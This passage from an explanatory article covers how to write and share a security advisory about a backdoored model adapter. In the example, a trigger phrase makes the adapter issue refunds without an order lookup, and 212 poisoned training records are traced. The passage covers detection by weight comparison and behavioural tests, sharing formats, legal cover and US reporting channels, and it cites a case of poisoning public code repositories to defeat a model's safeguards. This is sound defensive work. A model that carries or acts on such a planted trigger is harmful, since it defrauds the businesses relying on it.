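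| Expected rates with the phrase | Nothing | 94% for the adapter, 86% for the 4-bit copy, 31% for the translation merge |
| False-positive evidence | Clean models skip the lookup in about 3 of 10,000 refunds | With the phrase, clean adapters skipped no lookups in 300 requests. The weight comparison flagged none of 600 clean adapters |
| Data source | A dataset called shop-dialogs, version 3, with the hashes of 212 poisoned records | The account that contributed the records |
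| Confidence | High that the file has the backdoor, because a second laboratory repeated the test. High that somebody wrote the records deliberately. No judgment about Shopdesk's publisher | Both laboratories' full results |
| Advice | Go back to version 1.1, and make the shop's software refuse any refund without a lookup | Block the phrase in the meantime, and keep it out of support tickets and AI tools |
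| Handling label | TLP:CLEAR | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Expiry | None for the hashes. The sender will review the log search on March 1, 2027 | The phrase becomes public on January 12, 2027 |

A real advisory would print every hash in full.

The public part is enough for most shops. Its most useful advice is probably to enforce the lookup in ordinary software, which stops the payload in every copy of the model, including copies nobody has identified. If every shop did this, the phrase would be useless to a thief and the sender could publish it immediately. The log search only produces leads, because a shop that issues 50,000 refunds a year should expect about 15 innocent matches.

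Hosts need the restricted part because file hashes miss most altered copies. Suppose a host compares its 20,000 adapters for Alder-8B with the sample of weight changes. The sender saw no false alarms on 600 clean adapters, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence, and the host might get up to 100 false alarms. The host then runs the forty-request test on every adapter the comparison flagged. Clean adapters produced no hits in 300 requests, so their hit rate could be as high as 1%. Even at that rate, a clean adapter would reach five hits in forty independent requests only about once in 20,000 tests. The host can therefore clear nearly all the false alarms without running all 20,000 adapters.

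The advisory gives separate confidence levels because the sender knows some things much better than others. The 212 records are good evidence that somebody intended the backdoor, but not that Shopdesk's publisher did. A single label of "high confidence" would hide that difference.

The expiry dates differ for a similar reason. The hash will always identify the same bad file, but the log search will stop working once a new version of the shop software records lookups differently. It would then either miss real cases or flag every refund.

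### Who may read the restricted part?

The labels in the advisory come from the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The current version has five labels:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
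| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The choice between the two amber labels determines whether shops can receive the phrase. Under TLP:AMBER, each host could pass it to any client that needed it, possibly thousands of shops. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would keep it inside the host companies, so a shop that runs an altered copy on its own machines would have to ask the sender or a host to test that copy.

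Recipients follow the protocol voluntarily, and breaking it breaches trust but usually carries no legal penalty. The labels also have no end date, so the advisory has to state separately when the phrase becomes public.

### Fitting the advisory into existing formats

Security teams exchange much of their data in formats that software can read, which avoids retyping warnings. The main standard is STIX 2.1, which the standards body OASIS maintains. Many teams also use MISP, an open-source sharing platform with its own catalog of templates, called objects. MITRE's ATLAS is a catalog of attack techniques against AI systems, similar to ATT&CK. It only provides common names for what attackers did, so most of an advisory's contents don't fit in it.

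| Field | STIX 2.1 | MISP | MITRE ATLAS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Indicator | `file` object | None | Fits |
| Log search | Indicator with a log rule | Detection rule | None | Fits |
| Advice | Course of action | `course-of-action` object | General mitigations | Fits |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 100 on each object | Tag | None | Fits, if each claim has its own object |
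| Handling label | Data marking | Tag | None | Fits, with an extension for the current labels |
| Expiry | End date on each indicator | Dates on each item | None | Fits for indicators, but not for the label |
| Payload | Attack pattern, in words | `attack-pattern` object | Depends on the payload | Fits only as a description |
| Trigger | No suitable object | `ai-chat-prompt` object | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Needs an extension in STIX |
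| Base model and descendants | Links between files, but no model object | Links between `file` objects | None | Needs an extension |
| Dataset and records | File hashes, but no dataset object | `file` objects | Poison Training Data | Needs an extension |
| Sample of weight changes | Attachment | Attachment | None | Fits nowhere as usable data |
| Confirmation test and expected rates | Note | `annotation` object | None | Fits nowhere except as free text |
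| False-positive evidence | Note | `annotation` object | None | Fits nowhere except as free text |

In STIX, the match on Shopdesk's file takes one short line, `[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '…']`, and any tool that reads STIX can use it. The rest of the warning is harder to express. OASIS has tests of whether different products can exchange STIX data, and they cover subjects including indicators, malware, vulnerabilities, sightings and courses of action, but not AI models. The STIX malware object lists "backdoor" among its suggested types, but it is meant for malicious code. If a sender used it to describe Shopdesk, a receiver's tools would search for a program that doesn't exist.

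A good file hash almost never produces a false positive, so the standard formats never needed a place for error rates. A behavioral test is of little use without its error rates. A new object would need fields for the test's settings and for the number of trials and hits, counted separately for the suspect and clean models.

Anyone can add such an object to STIX as an extension. Under OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025), the author writes a definition, documentation, examples and a schema that software can use to check the data. OASIS can list the extension in a public collection or adopt it into a later version of the standard. A group of companies can also keep an extension private, which would suit the hosts that receive the restricted part.

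Extensions could cause problems in an emergency because receivers are free to ignore any they don't support, and a standard validator accepts unknown ones. A host's software could report that Shopdesk's advisory was valid and load the file hash, but silently skip the trigger, the test and the descendants. It might also skip the sharing restriction, because the labels of the current Traffic Light Protocol are themselves an extension. It is safer to send the two parts as separate files, put the hashes in standard fields, and agree on the extension with the hosts beforehand.

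MISP may be a quicker place to start. Its catalog already has an object for a chat prompt, though apparently none for a model. MISP's maintainers invite users to propose new objects and usually accept those that fit existing uses. They argue that threats change quickly while standard formats change slowly, and STIX is an example. *CTI4AI* (Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal, 2022) proposed an adapted STIX object for sharing threats found by attacking AI models in tests, but STIX 2.1 still has no model object.

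### Two catalogs with gaps

ATLAS lists the attacker's use of a trigger as technique AML.T0043.004, Insert Backdoor Trigger. The definition refers to a "perceptual trigger" that may be imperceptible to people, which fits a mark on a picture better than a phrase in a customer's message, but an analyst would still recognize the Shopdesk case in it.

D3FEND, another MITRE catalog, is supposed to help with the next step by connecting defenses to attack techniques through artifacts, meaning the files, processes or network traffic that both involve. The page for MITRE's *Insert Backdoor Trigger* has an empty artifact list and a request for contributions, so software that relies on D3FEND to suggest defenses can't suggest any for this technique. Stored prompts, model files and training records would be reasonable artifacts to add.

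A CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, would at least give everyone the same name for the problem. Flaws in the programs that load models get CVE numbers, but it is unsettled whether a backdoor in the weights can. The closest precedent may be XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, which received a CVE number in 2024 after an attacker planted malicious code in it. By that logic, a poisoned release of a legitimate model could qualify, and Shopdesk might, if its publisher was innocent. A stranger's malicious adapter is more like ordinary malware, which doesn't normally get a CVE number.

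Even if a backdoored model had a CVE number, the CVE record would only partly replace the advisory. The record identifies affected products by name and version, so it wouldn't match a merge of that model published under a different name.

### Channels in December 2026

Model hubs, the sites that distribute models, should probably get the warning first, because they can stop new downloads immediately and test every related file they store. But a hub can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and it often doesn't know who has them. The sender has to contact every hub separately, because a file that one hub has disabled may still be available from another, as happened with one of malspark's files.

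In the United States, the official channel is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) invites AI developers, providers and users to report incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. CISA says it will check, anonymize and add to what it receives, then pass it on according to its Traffic Light label. The playbook includes a checklist that covers a good deal of Shopdesk's advisory:

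- the model's name, version, architecture, source and developer
- hashes and other indicators of compromise
- an adversarial prompt together with the response, which is a natural place for the trigger and payload
- the sender's level of confidence
- fixes, including a return to an earlier model

The checklist has no line for the base model, known descendants, expected rates or false positives, although CISA welcomes information that doesn't follow the list. The playbook doesn't cover safety risks to life, health, property or the environment. It may therefore be unclear whether it covers a backdoor that makes a medical model give dangerous advice, since that is a security breach with a safety consequence.

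CISA's role is also uncertain. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that public discussions of President Trump's new AI task force have left the agency out, and that experts think the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. But a report that Johnson (2026) covers in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* recommends formally designating AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency.

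The newest government channel, Gold Eagle, has a different purpose. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, it aims to find and patch AI-discovered software vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them. Its platform for outside reports was already receiving them at the launch. An executive order created the clearinghouse in June 2026, and the White House presented it in mid-July. The Treasury Department manages it, and Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as bringing AI developers together with providers of essential services.

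Shopdesk is a poor fit for Gold Eagle because it can't be patched. The publisher can withdraw the adapter and train a new one, but nobody can send a small correction to every merge and quantized copy. The AI task force also focuses on a different kind of problem. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes a November 12 discussion about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, whereas Shopdesk is an attack on the AI itself.

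Large developers also have a private channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum would be a good place to warn members about poisoned web text that they might all collect, but the shops that use Shopdesk don't belong to it.

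### The case for an AI-ISAC

An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis center, collects and distributes warnings for one sector, such as banking or water. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI, which Cybersecurity Dive notes would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said that a memo about the center was still "pre-decisional" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to design the center well enough that the industry wouldn't set up a rival later. The center does not seem to have launched since.

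Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue for such a center with backdoors specifically in mind. They want the Department of Homeland Security to establish it so that leading AI developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence. They argue that market incentives alone won't produce enough protection against tampering. Companies already work hard to prevent service failures because those cost them money right away, but a hidden backdoor may cost the developer nothing until somebody finds it.

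Their report opens with an imagined attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers poison public code repositories so that a popular coding agent adds subtle flaws to American software. The developer discovers the backdoor nine months after the attack begins, and by then nobody can separate the safe code from the rest. Two-way sharing could shorten such a delay. The agencies might know that a foreign service was studying a company's data filters, and the company might have seen odd behavior in its model. Neither might have enough evidence to act alone.

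Banerjee and Aarne also cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Other developers train on public code too, so a list of those repositories would have been useful to all of them. A sharing center could have delivered it in a day.

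The argument is persuasive for a handful of large developers but has much less bearing on everyone else, because Banerjee and Aarne deliberately limit their report to the most advanced systems. A center built on their plan might never hear about Shopdesk, and a small shop would have no reason to join. The center would need to publish the public parts of its advisories and work closely with the hubs.

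Some of the threats they describe would also leave large parts of an advisory blank. They expect that attackers may eventually train models with secret loyalties, which would pursue an attacker's interests in many situations without waiting for a trigger. For such a model, the sender could give hashes, lineage and examples of suspicious behavior, but no trigger phrase to try and no simple test with expected rates.

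### A law that expires on December 11

Companies often ask their lawyers before they share anything about an attack. In the United States, the main legal protection for sharing comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act's original ten-year term ended in 2025, and it has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). As of December 5, 2026, it is in force but will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it.

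A longer renewal is possible but blocked for now. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked for a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill. The House version includes the extension, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants new limits on CISA first because he believes the agency has threatened free speech. The administration's cyber officials favor a simple extension.

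While it is in force, the Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing and from antitrust liability. Information they give the government is exempt from public-records requests, and regulators can't use it in enforcement actions against them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that companies may share less if these protections end. The government's automated system for exchanging indicators might continue if the Act lapses, because work on it began under other laws.

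The protections apply only to a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". Neither definition mentions AI, and CISA says AI-related information counts to the extent that it meets the definitions. The wording in U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) is broad, though, and most of Shopdesk's advisory seems to qualify.

The trigger phrase is probably an indicator. The law's definition of an indicator includes information necessary to describe a method of defeating a security control, and the phrase defeats one by getting around the order check. The definition also includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law forbids disclosing it. A weight signature fits better under defensive measures, which the law defines as a "signature, technique, or other measure" that detects a known or suspected threat. The confirmation test should also qualify as a defensive measure,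 since that definition includes procedures.

Some backdoors would be harder to classify as cybersecurity threats, which must involve an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its information. A payload that steals passwords clearly meets this requirement. A payload that slants a model's political advice might not, although a lawyer could argue that it damages the integrity of information. A natural trojan, a weakness that nobody planted, involves no unauthorized effort until somebody exploits it, but it could still count as a security vulnerability if it helps defeat a security control.

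The word "necessary" may also exclude parts of an advisory. Receivers don't need a theory about the attacker's identity to find Shopdesk, so that theory may have no protection. Senders must also remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. If the trigger is a person's voice, that person's identity is directly related, but a lawyer would surely want to review it first.

These readings are uncertain because no court seems to have ruled on a trigger or a weight signature. Some observers want Congress to expand the definitions when it renews the Act, and one sentence naming AI models and their training data would remove much of the doubt. The Act is a US law written mainly for exchanges among companies and with the government, so it may not cover a public blog post or protect a sender from a lawsuit in another country.

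### Why a company might stay silent, or a receiver might doubt

Even with legal protection, a company may not want rivals and customers to know that it used a backdoored model. A detailed advisory can reveal which base models the company relies on, what it keeps in its logs and how long the backdoor went unnoticed. The Act protects proprietary information in the government's hands, but it can't stop customers from drawing conclusions. An intermediary such as CISA or a sharing center helps more, because it can remove the sender's name. Receivers then lose some context but can still run the test.

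False accusations are a stronger reason for caution. Kruger's triggers for the Jane Street models looked convincing but were wrong, and a similar mistake about a small company's product could ruin the company. The evidence a sender needs should depend on how much harm the advice would do if it were wrong. Going back to Shopdesk version 1.1 would do a shop almost no harm, so one laboratory's result might justify an early warning. Advice to abandon Alder-8B and everything built on it would need much better evidence, including clean controls and a second laboratory's result.

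The sender should also contact the publisher before going public, unless it suspects the publisher, and include any reply in the warning. If the warning turns out to be wrong, the sender needs to withdraw it everywhere it was shared. STIX helps with this because a sender can mark an object as revoked, and receivers' software can then stop using it automatically.

An attacker could also issue a false warning to drive users away from a sound model or persuade a company to block a harmless phrase. Worse, the warning could recommend a "clean" replacement that contains the real backdoor, or attach a testing program that is malware. A digital signature would rule out crude impersonation but not a dishonest or hacked sender.

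Receivers of the restricted part can resist this much better because they can try the phrase themselves. If the test confirms the backdoor, it hardly matters who sent the warning. Readers of the public part have to rely on the sender's reputation until January 12, when the phrase becomes public and they can test it too.

The restricted group can have a hostile member too. Banerjee and Aarne include foreign states and company insiders among the likely attackers, and either might have someone working at a host. That person would learn which trigger the defenders had found and could warn the attacker to switch to another model. The sender can limit the damage by keeping the group small and the delay short. Receivers in both groups should run tests with their own software and get any replacement model from its original publisher, not from a link in the warning.
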